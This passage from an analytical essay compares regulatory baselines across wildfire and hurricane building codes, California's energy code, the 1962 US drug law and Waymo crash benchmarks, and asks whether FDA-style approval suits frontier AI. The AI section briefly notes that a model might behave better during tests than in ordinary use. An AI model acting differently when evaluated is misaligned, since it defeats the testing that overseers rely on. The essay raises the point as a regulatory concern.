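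These thresholds leave out some benefits, including lower firefighting costs and the value of protection to people with too little insurance. They also treat homeowners as identical, though some would mind giving up a wooden deck much more than others. In *Externalities in the Wildland*, Kunreuther, Demidov and colleagues (2022) used fire simulations for California and concluded that protecting every home will rarely be the best policy.

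### Florida's hurricane code

Hurricane Andrew showed in 1992 that Florida builders had been putting up weak houses for decades. Florida adopted a strict statewide code in 2001, much as California had tightened its codes after the Oakland fire. New homes in Florida needed stronger connections between roof and walls, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, windows that could withstand flying debris. Local codes already existed, so the baseline for judging the statewide code is those local codes plus whatever builders had learned from Andrew.

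In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance payments and found that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72 percent. It saved about $6 for every $1 of added cost and paid for itself in about eight years. In BRINK's *Building for Disaster*, they explain that homes built to the code suffered 53 percent less damage, and that the reduction rises to 72 percent when the lower number of claims is included.

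The savings ratio ranged from 2.67 to 7.93 depending on the sample of losses, and an earlier version of the study, described in The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, put it at 2.37 over 50 years. All of these estimates favor the code, but the calculation assumes that the next 50 years will be as windy as 2001 to 2010. Seven hurricanes struck Florida in that period, all in 2004 and 2005, and the state then went nearly eleven years without another. If hurricanes came half as often as the study assumes, the $6 in savings would fall to about $3.

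The 72 percent figure also combines the effect of the code with the effect of a house's age, because a roof from 1980 had been exposed to the sun for about 25 years before the storms of 2004 and 2005. Some of the improvement may also predate the code. NAHB's *Damage Assessment from Hurricanes Harvey and Irma* describes a study that found that Florida homes built after 1994 withstood wind better. The NAHB, the home builders' trade association, commissioned that study and has an interest in how strict codes are.

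Wolf and Takeuchi (2026), in *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, accounted for the age of homes by comparing those built just before the code took effect with those built just after, a method called regression discontinuity. Their data covered more than a million homes, and they used aerial and satellite images taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017 to find the blue tarps that owners put over damaged roofs. They found that homes built under the code were about 22 percent less likely to suffer wind damage, and that the damage was about 27 percent less severe, according to Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026).

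Wolf and Takeuchi's appendix shows how much the baseline matters. In the counties where the new code was the larger change, Irma damaged 6.8 percent of homes built from 1999 to 2001 and 4.0 percent of those built from 2002 to 2005, a drop of 41 percent. The estimate of 22 percent is about half that because the method allows for gradual improvement from one building year to the next. Widening the comparison to 1996 through 2008 raises the severity figure from 27 to 45 percent. Wolf and Takeuchi calculated the 27 percent over all homes, not just damaged ones as the university describes it. It therefore already reflects the lower number damaged, and adding it to the 22 percent would count that reduction twice.

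The 72 percent figure should therefore be compared with 27 percent, and the gap has several causes besides age. The Irma figure comes from a single storm. By 2017 many older homes also had new roofs, which had to meet the code, so the comparison group had improved. Insurance payments also exaggerate differences in damage. If the owner pays the first $4,000, reducing damage from $6,000 to $4,000 cuts it by a third, but the insurer's payment falls from $2,000 to zero.

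*Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage* (Dehring and Halek, 2013) appears to contradict all this. It examined 264 homes on the barrier islands of Lee County after Hurricane Charley in 2004 and found that homes built under newer rules suffered more damage. In one type of flood zone, the difference was almost 57 percent.

The Cato Institute's *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses?* tests federal flood standards that the county adopted in 1984 and a coastal building line that the state redrew in 1991, not the 2001 code. The baseline was an older county code that was often stricter. Among the 200 properties for which the study compares requirements, the 1984 change lowered the minimum building height for 71 and raised it for only 17. Some homes that would have needed deep piles under the old code could stand on weaker foundations under the new rules. The study is good evidence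 that replacing a strict rule with a laxer one leads to more damage, but it has little bearing on whether strict codes work.

The result for the 1991 line, where newer homes had 47.5 percent more damage, is harder to explain. Builders anticipated the change and obtained all 23 of that year's permits on the seaward side of the line before it took effect at the end of May, so homes from before and after that date may differ in more than the rules they followed.

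Flood regulation looks much better when the baseline is no rule. *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) estimates that Florida's floodplain rules cut expected flood damage by 60 percent, with a quarter of the reduction coming from people building elsewhere. Dehring and Halek's comparison of damaged houses can't detect that benefit, because it leaves out the houses that were never built in dangerous places.

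### Why houses are easier to judge than reactors

Wildfires destroyed about 21,600 of the homes in the Californian study's data, while American power reactors have had one core melt. If homes burned independently of one another, a sample of about 130 old homes and 130 new ones would usually be enough to detect a 16-point difference. They do not, so the sample must be larger, but it is still far smaller than the 100,000 reactor-years needed to detect a halving of meltdown risk.

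The houses are also similar enough to compare, and the codes cover only some of them. Two houses on one street may differ in little except the year they were built, whereas two reactors licensed under different rules usually differ in design, owner and site. Headwaters Economics' *Tracking western states' diverse approaches to wildfire building codes* lists Arizona, Idaho, New Mexico and Wyoming among the states that leave wildfire codes to local governments, so coverage remains uneven and future fires will provide more comparisons.

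The frequency of disasters is still uncertain, as it is for reactors. For a new Californian home with an average number of neighbors, the fire code's benefits fall short of its costs at a yearly fire risk of 0.3 percent and easily exceed them at 0.6 percent. The federal risk estimates that Baylis and Boomhower used describe conditions in 2014, and scientists expect the risk to keep rising.

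## Why estimates of California's home energy code disagree

Estimates of what California's 1978 energy code for new houses saved range from about 80 percent of a household's energy to nothing measurable. They differ because they use different baselines, and because some count all of a household's energy while others count only electricity or cooling.

### The 80 percent forecast

In 1979 the California Energy Commission, which writes the code, set a goal of cutting electricity and gas use in typical buildings built after 1990 by at least 80 percent. Its cost-benefit analysis of the 1980 standards projected similar savings. *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?* (Levinson 2016) reprints the analysis's page for a detached house in Sacramento. The standards would add about $8,000 to construction costs, a tenth of the median home price, and cut the house's energy use from 187 million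 to 43 million British thermal units (BTU) a year, or 77 percent. The average projected cut across 16 regions was 75 percent.

The forecast's baseline was a "business as usual" house whose builder spent nothing on insulation, shading or caulking. By 1980 nobody could legally build such a house in California, because the state had required insulation in the walls and ceilings of new homes since February 1975 (Feinbaum 1981, *The California Experience with Energy Conservation Standards for Buildings*). Even a frozen baseline would have included that insulation, so the forecast credited the new standards with savings from the older rule.

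The baseline house's energy use also seems too high. In a 2003 state survey, the average detached house used about 77 million BTU, including its refrigerator and televisions. Some of the difference may be because Sacramento's weather is harsher than the coast's and many older houses had been improved by 2003. The Commission may also have counted the fuel that power plants burn to make electricity, but tripling the survey's electricity figure to allow for that raises the average to only about 125 million BTU.

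Some supporters of the code say nobody expected it to cut a household's total energy use by 80 percent. David Goldstein of the environmental group NRDC took part in the original hearings. In *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?*, he argues that the 80 percent figure described what codes could eventually achieve and covered only the uses they regulated, mainly heating, cooling and hot water. He is probably right about the scope, since lighting is the only other energy use on the Sacramento cost list. But he recalls an expected saving of about 15 percent from the standards then under discussion, which is hard to reconcile with the 77 percent in the Commission's own analysis.

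### Old houses and new ones

Levinson, an economist at Georgetown University, matched surveys from 2003 and 2009 to the utility bills of about 14,000 detached Californian houses. The newer houses used a third less gas than older ones but 50 percent more electricity. They were also larger, had more occupants and stood in less temperate places, so he controlled for those differences. In simplified form, his first model is:

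log of yearly energy use = effect of building era + house and occupants + region and survey year

With these controls, houses built after 1990 used 10 to 15 percent less electricity than those built before the code, though the difference was not statistically significant. They used up to 25 percent less gas.

People who like air conditioning may choose efficient houses, which would hide some of the code's effect. Levinson notes that such sorting fits poorly with a main argument for energy codes, that buyers can't see insulation and won't pay for it. He still tried to account for it by looking at unusually hot months, when a well-insulated house should need less extra electricity than a drafty one.

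He found the opposite. Each additional 10 cooling degree-days, equivalent to one day averaging 75°F instead of 65°F, raised a month's electricity use by about half a percentage point more in houses built after 1990 than in those built before 1940. Gas use in cold months rose only slightly less in the newer houses.

One possible reason is that older houses have taller trees around them. Levinson cites a study of Florida homes that used 3 percent more electricity in the year after nearby trees came down. Another is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something once it becomes cheaper to run. The American Economic Association's *Have green building codes succeeded in saving energy?* (2016) gives the example of a family that, on a mildly hot day, would open the windows or go to the pool if their house were drafty, but would turn on the air conditioning if it were efficient.

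### The same comparison in other states

Levinson's third comparison used national surveys covering about 1,900 houses in California and 15,900 elsewhere. If the code worked, energy use should fall more from old houses to new ones in California than in states with laxer rules. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, but it compares houses of different ages instead of the years before and after a rule. California's houses used less energy than those elsewhere, but the gap was no larger for houses built since 1978 than for older ones.

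The comparison group had also changed, as it had when fire-rated roofing spread beyond the areas covered by California's wildfire rules. Energy Innovation (2015), a climate policy group that Levinson had asked for comments, pointed out that other states copied California's energy codes and that manufacturers sold appliances nationwide that met California's standards. Levinson had described the same spillover in an earlier article.

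The spillover could hide a modest saving, but probably not one of 75 percent. Climate Policy Initiative's *Codes to Cleaner Buildings* compared states with and without energy codes and found roughly 10 percent less energy use per housing unit in states with codes. States that adopt codes may have thriftier residents anyway, so this could overstate the effect. But if codes cut energy use by 10 percent in every new house in Levinson's comparison group, and California's new houses improved by the same amount as those houses, then California's code also saved about 10 percent.

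### Houses built on either side of 1978

*Residential Building Codes Do Save Energy* (Novan, Smith and Zhou, 2022) used hourly electricity records for 158,112 houses in Sacramento. It compared houses built just after 1978 with similar ones built just before, and found that the newer ones used 8 to 13 percent less electricity for cooling. Hourly records help separate cooling from other electricity use because air conditioning follows the outdoor temperature, while a refrigerator runs much the same at any hour.

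Houses built a few years apart are likely to have similar layouts, trees and residents, so slightly older houses are a better baseline than houses built decades earlier. But this comparison probably understates what energy rules achieved, because the slightly older houses already had to meet the 1975 insulation rules and the slightly newer ones often did not meet the full 1978 code. A group funded by the construction industry sued, and a court set aside several insulation and window requirements, which did not take effect until September 1980. Feinbaum adds that many local officials seem to have paid little attention to enforcement for most of a year while the case went on.

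Comparing houses built just before and just after a rule can mislead when all of them are still new. Levinson describes a study by Grant Jacobsen and Matthew Kotchen, which found that houses built after Gainesville, Florida, tightened its code in 2002 used 4 percent less electricity and 6 percent less gas. In *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?* (2014), an early version of his own study, Levinson guessed that both differences came from the houses' newness and would disappear. When Kotchen checked ten years after the original study, the electricity saving had gone, but the gas saving had doubled. Newness is not a problem in Sacramento, because the houses there were decades old when smart meters recorded their energy use.

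Novan and colleagues also compared their measured savings with the code's projected cost and concluded that the code passes a cost-benefit test. The savings and the cost may use different baselines. If the projected cost starts from an uninsulated house, as in the 1980 analysis, it includes the cost of insulation that builders already had to install. The code would then pass by a wider margin than they found.

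| Estimate | Baseline | Outcome measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1980 | House with no insulation | Calculated energy use, probably for regulated uses only | 75% less on average | Ignores the 1975 insulation rules |
| Levinson, by building era | Californian houses from before 1978 | Total electricity; gas | 10–15% less electricity; up to 25% less gas | Gas use was already falling in houses built before the code |
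| Levinson, hot months | Older Californian houses | Rise in electricity use with heat | Slightly larger rise in newer houses | Trees, air conditioners and habits may differ |
| Levinson, other states | Gap between old and new houses elsewhere | Total electricity; all energy | No extra saving in California | Other states copied the code |
| Novan and colleagues | Sacramento houses from just before 1978 | Electricity for cooling | 8–13% less | One city, and the older houses already had to have insulation |

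### Total electricity and cooling

The 2014 version of Levinson's study dealt mostly with electricity and found "no evidence" that houses built under the code used less of it. *California building codes* (2015), from ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, replied that electricity use was a poor measure of the code's effect. Gas heats 93 percent of Californian homes, and air conditioning accounts for only about 10 percent of their electricity. If codes cut air conditioning use by 30 percent, total electricity use would fall by 3 percent. ACEEE guessed that two of those three points came from efficiency standards for air conditioners, which also apply to replacements in older houses. That leaves a difference of about 1 percent in electricity use between old and new houses.

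The Sacramento result fits this calculation well. If cooling makes up a tenth of electricity use, cutting it by 8 to 13 percent lowers the total by about 1 percent. Cooling's share would be higher in a hot city like Sacramento, but Levinson's data could not reliably detect even a 10 to 15 percent difference in total electricity use, so his failure to find a clear saving there doesn't contradict Novan and colleagues.

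Levinson's results for hot months are harder to reconcile with those of the Sacramento study, because extra electricity in hot weather mostly goes to cooling. Levinson also cites a study of Riverside, California, by Howard Chong, who likewise found that electricity use rose more with heat in houses built after 1978. For the effect of the 1978 rules themselves, the Sacramento study deserves more weight because it compares houses closer in age. It doesn't test the later revisions, which also applied to many of the newer houses in Levinson's data.

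Levinson's choice of houses may also have excluded one of the code's effects. He left out the 7 percent with electric heating or hot water, both of which the 1978 code sharply restricted unless a builder could show they were worth the cost. About 15 percent of houses built in the late 1970s had one or the other, and very few of the most recent ones do. Goldstein credits the code for this decline, while Levinson credits the end of a marketing campaign for all-electric homes. Levinson got nearly identical results when he included these houses, but in the 2014 version he also controlled for the type of heating, which would remove the same effect.

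### Whether gas use would have kept falling

Both sides accept that newer houses use less gas, but they disagree about the baseline. In Levinson's 2014 figures, houses from the late 1970s used 8 million BTU less gas a year than those built before 1940, and the newest houses used another 8 million less. With a frozen baseline, the whole second drop counts as an effect of the code, but with a trend baseline little or none of it does, because Levinson saw no change in the pattern after 1978.

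ACEEE objects to assuming without evidence that the earlier trend would have continued. But a frozen baseline assumes that the trend would have stopped, which also needs evidence. NRDC objects that the first energy rules date from 1975, so they caused part of the earlier decline. The date is right, but gas use fell with each building era after the 1950s, and rules from 1975 can't explain why houses built in the 1960s and early 1970s used less gas than older ones.

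The improvement in other states suggests that gas use would have kept falling without California's code, unless codes were the main cause there too. The gas evidence best supports savings from the code of between zero and 25 percent, and probably well below 25 percent.

### Predicted savings and metered savings

Engineering forecasts of energy savings have also been too high for upgrades to existing homes. Levinson describes a Michigan study in which Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram encouraged a random group of eligible households to apply for free insulation and other improvements. They used the eligible households that were not encouraged as the baseline, so differences in who wanted an efficient home could not bias the comparison. The improvements saved only about a third of what energy auditors had predicted for the same homes. The estimate is less precise because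 few of the encouraged households followed through.

In Mexico, people who replaced their refrigerators under a subsidy program saved only a quarter of the electricity predicted, and those who replaced their air conditioners used more than before. A New Zealand home insulation program cut energy use by 1 percent. The rebound effect is an obvious explanation for the air conditioner result, but it played only a small role in Michigan, according to survey data reported by the American Economic Association.

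A forecast of savings can be too high because it overestimates energy use without the rule or underestimates energy use with it. Goldstein argues that any shortfall in California must come from the baseline, since models like the Commission's predict metered use to within a few percent. The uninsulated house in the 1980 analysis at least partly supports him. The distinction matters for climate policy because the state's forecasts of total energy use and emissions could still be accurate if only the baseline was wrong, but are too low if people in new houses use more energy than the models predict.

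The Commission now uses a more realistic baseline. In *Impact Analysis 2025 Update to the California Energy Code*, Shadd, Athalye and colleagues (2026) compared the code that took effect in January 2026 with the 2022 version it replaced. They simulated typical buildings under both codes in 16 climate zones, multiplied the differences by forecasts of construction, and estimated that the new code would save $3.3 billion in long-term energy system costs. They left out changes that matched new federal equipment standards. But their baseline assumes that everyone would otherwise build exactly to the old code, so it leaves out heat pumps that builders would have installed voluntarily.

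The new code requires heat pumps in more buildings, often in place of gas heating. Shadd and colleagues expect the code to increase electricity use in new single-family houses by about 220 billion BTU a year and reduce their gas use by 830 billion BTU. Anyone who checked only electricity bills would conclude that the code had increased energy use.

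## The 1962 US drug law and the decline in new medicines

Drug regulation, like reactor licensing, can keep a product off the market altogether, whereas an energy code changes how a house is built without stopping its construction. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1962 the company has had to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe.

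The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Economists still disagree about how much of that decline the law caused and whether the decline left patients worse off. This dispute also matters for AI, because people who want developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model often cite the FDA as the example to follow. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists many such proposals, including one that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made to Congress in 2023.

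### What the law added

A 1938 law gave the FDA at most 180 days to block a new drug as unsafe. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments removed that deadline, required companies to prove that their drugs worked as claimed, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that made minor changes to old drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. His bill probably passed only because of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

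The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, although some doctors received it for experimental use. That protection belongs in the baseline, so it doesn't count as a benefit of the 1962 law.

### Forecasting the missing drugs

Companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active ingredient nobody has sold before.

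Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the years 1948 to 1962 to predict what would have happened without the law. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when people buy more medicine, and that each year they close part of the gap:

new drugs this year = *k* × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already developed)

In the model, the number of drugs wanted depended on prescriptions and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and *k* was estimated at about two thirds. The model closely matched the rises and falls before 1962, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law. When Peltzman entered the actual prescriptions and spending for later years, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year. This was 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

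To value the missing drugs, he estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. The annual surplus from each year's new drugs fell from about $52 million before the law to about $10 million after it. Because people use a drug for many years, the $42 million annual loss had a present value of $420 million at a 10 percent discount rate.

If companies had been fooling doctors, some of that surplus would have been an illusion. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would have dropped such drugs as they gained experience. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had 8.3 percent of their markets a year after introduction and still had 8.3 percent three years later. He concluded that buyers had wasted very little, and that the law cost them $300 million to $400 million a year in lost surplus. Weaker price competition cost them about another $50 million. The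 net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescription drugs, though he warned against reading the estimates too literally.

### Britain as the baseline

Peltzman's model used only 15 years of data and did not account for how hard new drugs were to discover. It therefore counted anything else that reduced the number of new drugs after 1962 as an effect of the law.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes several rival explanations for the decline. Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that they would have held back even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly thought companies would have adopted new and more expensive safety tests anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits. A voluntary baseline should include both effects. The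 FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany.

Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison group because these explanations should apply there too. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered and introduced per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American decline had matched Britain's, the cost of a new drug would have tripled instead of rising sixfold, so the law roughly doubled it. More detailed versions of the calculation gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

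The comparison with Britain probably understates the law's effect in one respect, because British companies wanted to sell in the United States and so the American law raised their costs too. California's roof rules may similarly have changed what suppliers sold elsewhere. But Grabowski and colleagues treated all of 1962 as a year under the law, although Congress did not pass it until October. New drugs were already scarce that year, and Peltzman's model explains the scarcity without the law.

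They had only two years of British data from before 1962, too few to show that the two countries had been moving in parallel. But later data support their conclusion. When Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness, its output per research dollar fell 58 percent between 1966–70 and 1970–74, compared with 26 percent in the United States.

The table compares four baselines with the 16 new drugs a year that companies actually introduced. The British row uses the same research spending with or without the law. Without the law, cheaper research would probably have attracted more money, which would raise the figures.

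| Baseline | New drugs a year without the law | Lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 1962 | 27 | 11 |
| Average for 1951–62 | 42 | 25 |
| Peltzman's model | 41 | 25 |
| British path | 29–37 | 13–21 |

If the loss to buyers is proportional to the number of missing drugs, the British baseline reduces Peltzman's estimate of $300–400 million to between $150 million and $330 million. That is still a substantial loss, unless most of the missing drugs were useless.

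### Whether the lost drugs worked

Schmidt argued in 1974 that the supply of important drugs had not fallen. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts had no agreed list of important drugs and that most academic lists showed a decline. If the law had mainly removed useless drugs, the remaining ones should have sold better on average. By their figures, the average new drug's share of all drug sales instead fell from about 0.09 percent before the law to about 0.07 percent in 1967–71.

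Peltzman also checked evaluations by the American Medical Association. On a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Applied to his forecast, these shares imply that about 7 of the 25 drugs lost each year would have been doubtful and 18 useful.

His evidence from sales is weaker. Many patients recover without treatment or feel better because they expect to, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. Steady sales may show only that doctors had not learned which drugs were useless. Hospital purchases are slightly better evidence, because expert committees often choose which drugs a hospital stocks. Hospitals were slow to buy the new drugs of 1960–62 but doubled those drugs' share of their purchases over the next three years.

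Peltzman's main estimate also leaves out new combinations and rebranded copies of existing drugs, which fell from about 298 a year to 94. The AMA's experts were especially critical of combinations, so buyers may have saved money when fewer appeared. The law also let the FDA remove older drugs that did not work, and that review was still under way when he wrote. The evidence suggests that the law kept many useful drugs off the market but doesn't establish the size of the net loss.

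### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two thirds of that drop to the new system, which implies that about a third would have happened without it. As with Germany's closed reactors, the products already existed, so the estimate didn't require guessing what companies might have invented.

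In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and companies later withdrew as unsafe. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the new system and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

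The gain is an economic benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion, converted to life-years at $100,000 each, rather than a count of lives saved. It includes $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) estimate that reduced safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The top of that range is higher than the lowest estimate of the gain.

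The supposed upper bound is also too low. It relies on side effects that patients, doctors and companies reported to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004, caused heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of those cases were fatal and each person who died lost about 16 years of life, even the lower estimate amounts to more than 600,000 lost life-years.

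The share of that loss attributable to faster reviews depends on what would have happened under a slower review. If the FDA had approved Vioxx about seven months later, the drug would have spent roughly a tenth less time on the market, and patients would have lost about 65,000 fewer life-years. Faster reviews would still have had a net benefit in that case. If a slower review had kept Vioxx off the market, the harm avoided would exceed the estimated gain from speed. A large trial showed the heart risk in 2000, early enough for the FDA to consider it in a two-year review. But the FDA left Vioxx on sale after seeing those results, so a later approval seems more likely than a rejection.

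### Visible and invisible harm

Reporters can interview people injured by an approved drug, and Congress can question the officials responsible, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never know that it would have saved them. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, an extra six months of review means about 500 more deaths, but nobody can identify those people. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for another trial even when the delay will do more harm than good.

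Researchers can look for deaths from an approved drug in the scenario with the rule, but they can identify deaths from delay only by comparing that scenario with a baseline.

People other than regulators also face this pressure. Peltzman suggests that hospitals may have been slow to buy new drugs because a mistake would affect many patients and attract publicity, though slow committees could also explain the delay. Some of this caution would exist without the FDA, so that part belongs in a voluntary baseline.

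Harm from approved drugs is not always visible, either. A heart attack caused by Vioxx looked like any other heart attack. Patients who take a useless drug instead of one that works are just as hard to identify, and the 1962 law was partly meant to protect them. Harm from delay can be highly visible, as it was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people could follow the death toll every day. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

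### Evidence that raises demand

Buyers who can't tell good drugs from bad ones may avoid both. Reliable proof that a drug works could make them willing to buy more drugs, which would encourage companies to develop more. Private testers would struggle to supply that proof, because people could share the testers' findings without paying for them, and buyers might distrust a tester hired by the manufacturer.

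Peltzman considered this possibility, but found that new drugs took a smaller share of their markets after 1962, at similar prices relative to older drugs. That suggests approval did not raise demand for them. But if the law made doctors more confident in medicines generally, sales of old and new drugs could have risen together without changing the new drugs' share.

Such a rise would also distort his baseline, because his forecast uses the actual number of prescriptions after 1962. In his equation, each extra percentage point of yearly growth in prescriptions eventually adds about seven new drugs a year. If the law caused some of that growth, his forecast of 41 drugs without the law is too high.

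### Where approval would fit frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this combination makes a company test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator demands stronger evidence, and gives it a reason to behave well, because the same regulator will judge its next product.

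The system suits drugs because a drug is a fixed molecule and its developer is easy to identify. Companies can hardly hide trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists. Doctors have also studied dangers such as liver damage for decades, so reviewers know what to look for and can estimate how often such harms will occur.

Drug-style approval suits frontier AI less well. Developers and users can change a model after its release through further training or by connecting it to other software, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear rule for when a changed model should need new approval. An unapproved model could also do harm if somebody stole and used it, whereas an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf is nearly harmless. A regulator might therefore have to approve a model's training as well as its release.

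Testing is the other major difficulty. Nobody has well-established measures of catastrophic risk from AI, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, for example, did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

Approval fits better where only a few large companies can afford to build frontier models. Training one takes so much computing power that data center owners could detect it and tell a regulator. That advantage would shrink if training became cheap enough for small groups, or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules.

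Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale, and it took more than half a century to reach the 1962 requirements. Enforcement is still incomplete. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Regulators could start with lighter AI rules and learn from them, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that this is dangerous if an early mistake could be catastrophic.

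They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval have outweighed its harms. Measuring the harm from an approval requirement would be harder for AI, because Peltzman could count new chemical entities, while AI models are difficult to count when their developers keep changing them. A country without the rule could serve as a comparison group, as Britain did, but only if developers did not delay or alter their models everywhere to satisfy the strictest regulator.

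## Driverless cars judged against human drivers

Driverless cars are easier to judge than frontier models because researchers can count crashes and miles driven. Outcome data this good doesn't exist for any other AI safety rules. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run cars without a driver, and on which roads. Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how far the cars drove. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs a large robotaxi service, publishes its mileage voluntarily.

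When a state keeps driverless cars off a road, most of the passengers still travel, usually with a human driving. The human crash rate, which researchers call a benchmark, therefore belongs to the scenario with the rule, and the driverless rate to the baseline.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,020.

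The human crash rate starts from police records in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A Waymo that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

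Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. Finally, it divides the police figure by 0.68 to correct for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent.

The 32 percent is a national estimate, and reporting habits differ between cities. Crashes in which an airbag opens are a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to them. These were also 82 percent less frequent. A Waymo has no driver to injure and often no passenger, which lowers its injury count. Airbag crashes help with this objection too, because the airbags open even when the car is empty.

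The human crash rate used as the benchmark varies far more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the three cities range from 0.56 to 0.86. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 59 percent of the crashes it supposedly avoided, so an error in that city's benchmark would noticeably change the total number of avoided crashes.

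A Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. The main benchmark averages over the whole day, so it understates Waymo's advantage if robotaxi customers travel late at night more often than other people do.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare, as core melts are for reactors. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

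### An independent count

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

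They judged 22 percent of 736 crashes to be reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymos without a driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than the human one, a reduction almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Deciding which crashes were reportable was subjective, but even if twice as many Waymo crashes had been reportable, the rate would still have been 37 percent below the human one. The study relies on Waymo for the mileage.

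The results for individual cities are less reassuring. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's injury figures, however, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the IIHS result. If San Francisco drivers report fewer minor crashes than drivers elsewhere, the human crash rate there would look lower than it is. That would affect a count of all crashes more than a count of injuries.

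These results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. The IIHS researchers also found 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but had no mileage data to calculate a rate. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used mileage reported to a California regulator. Counting every crash in San Francisco, however minor, they found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's.

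### Better drivers and newer cars

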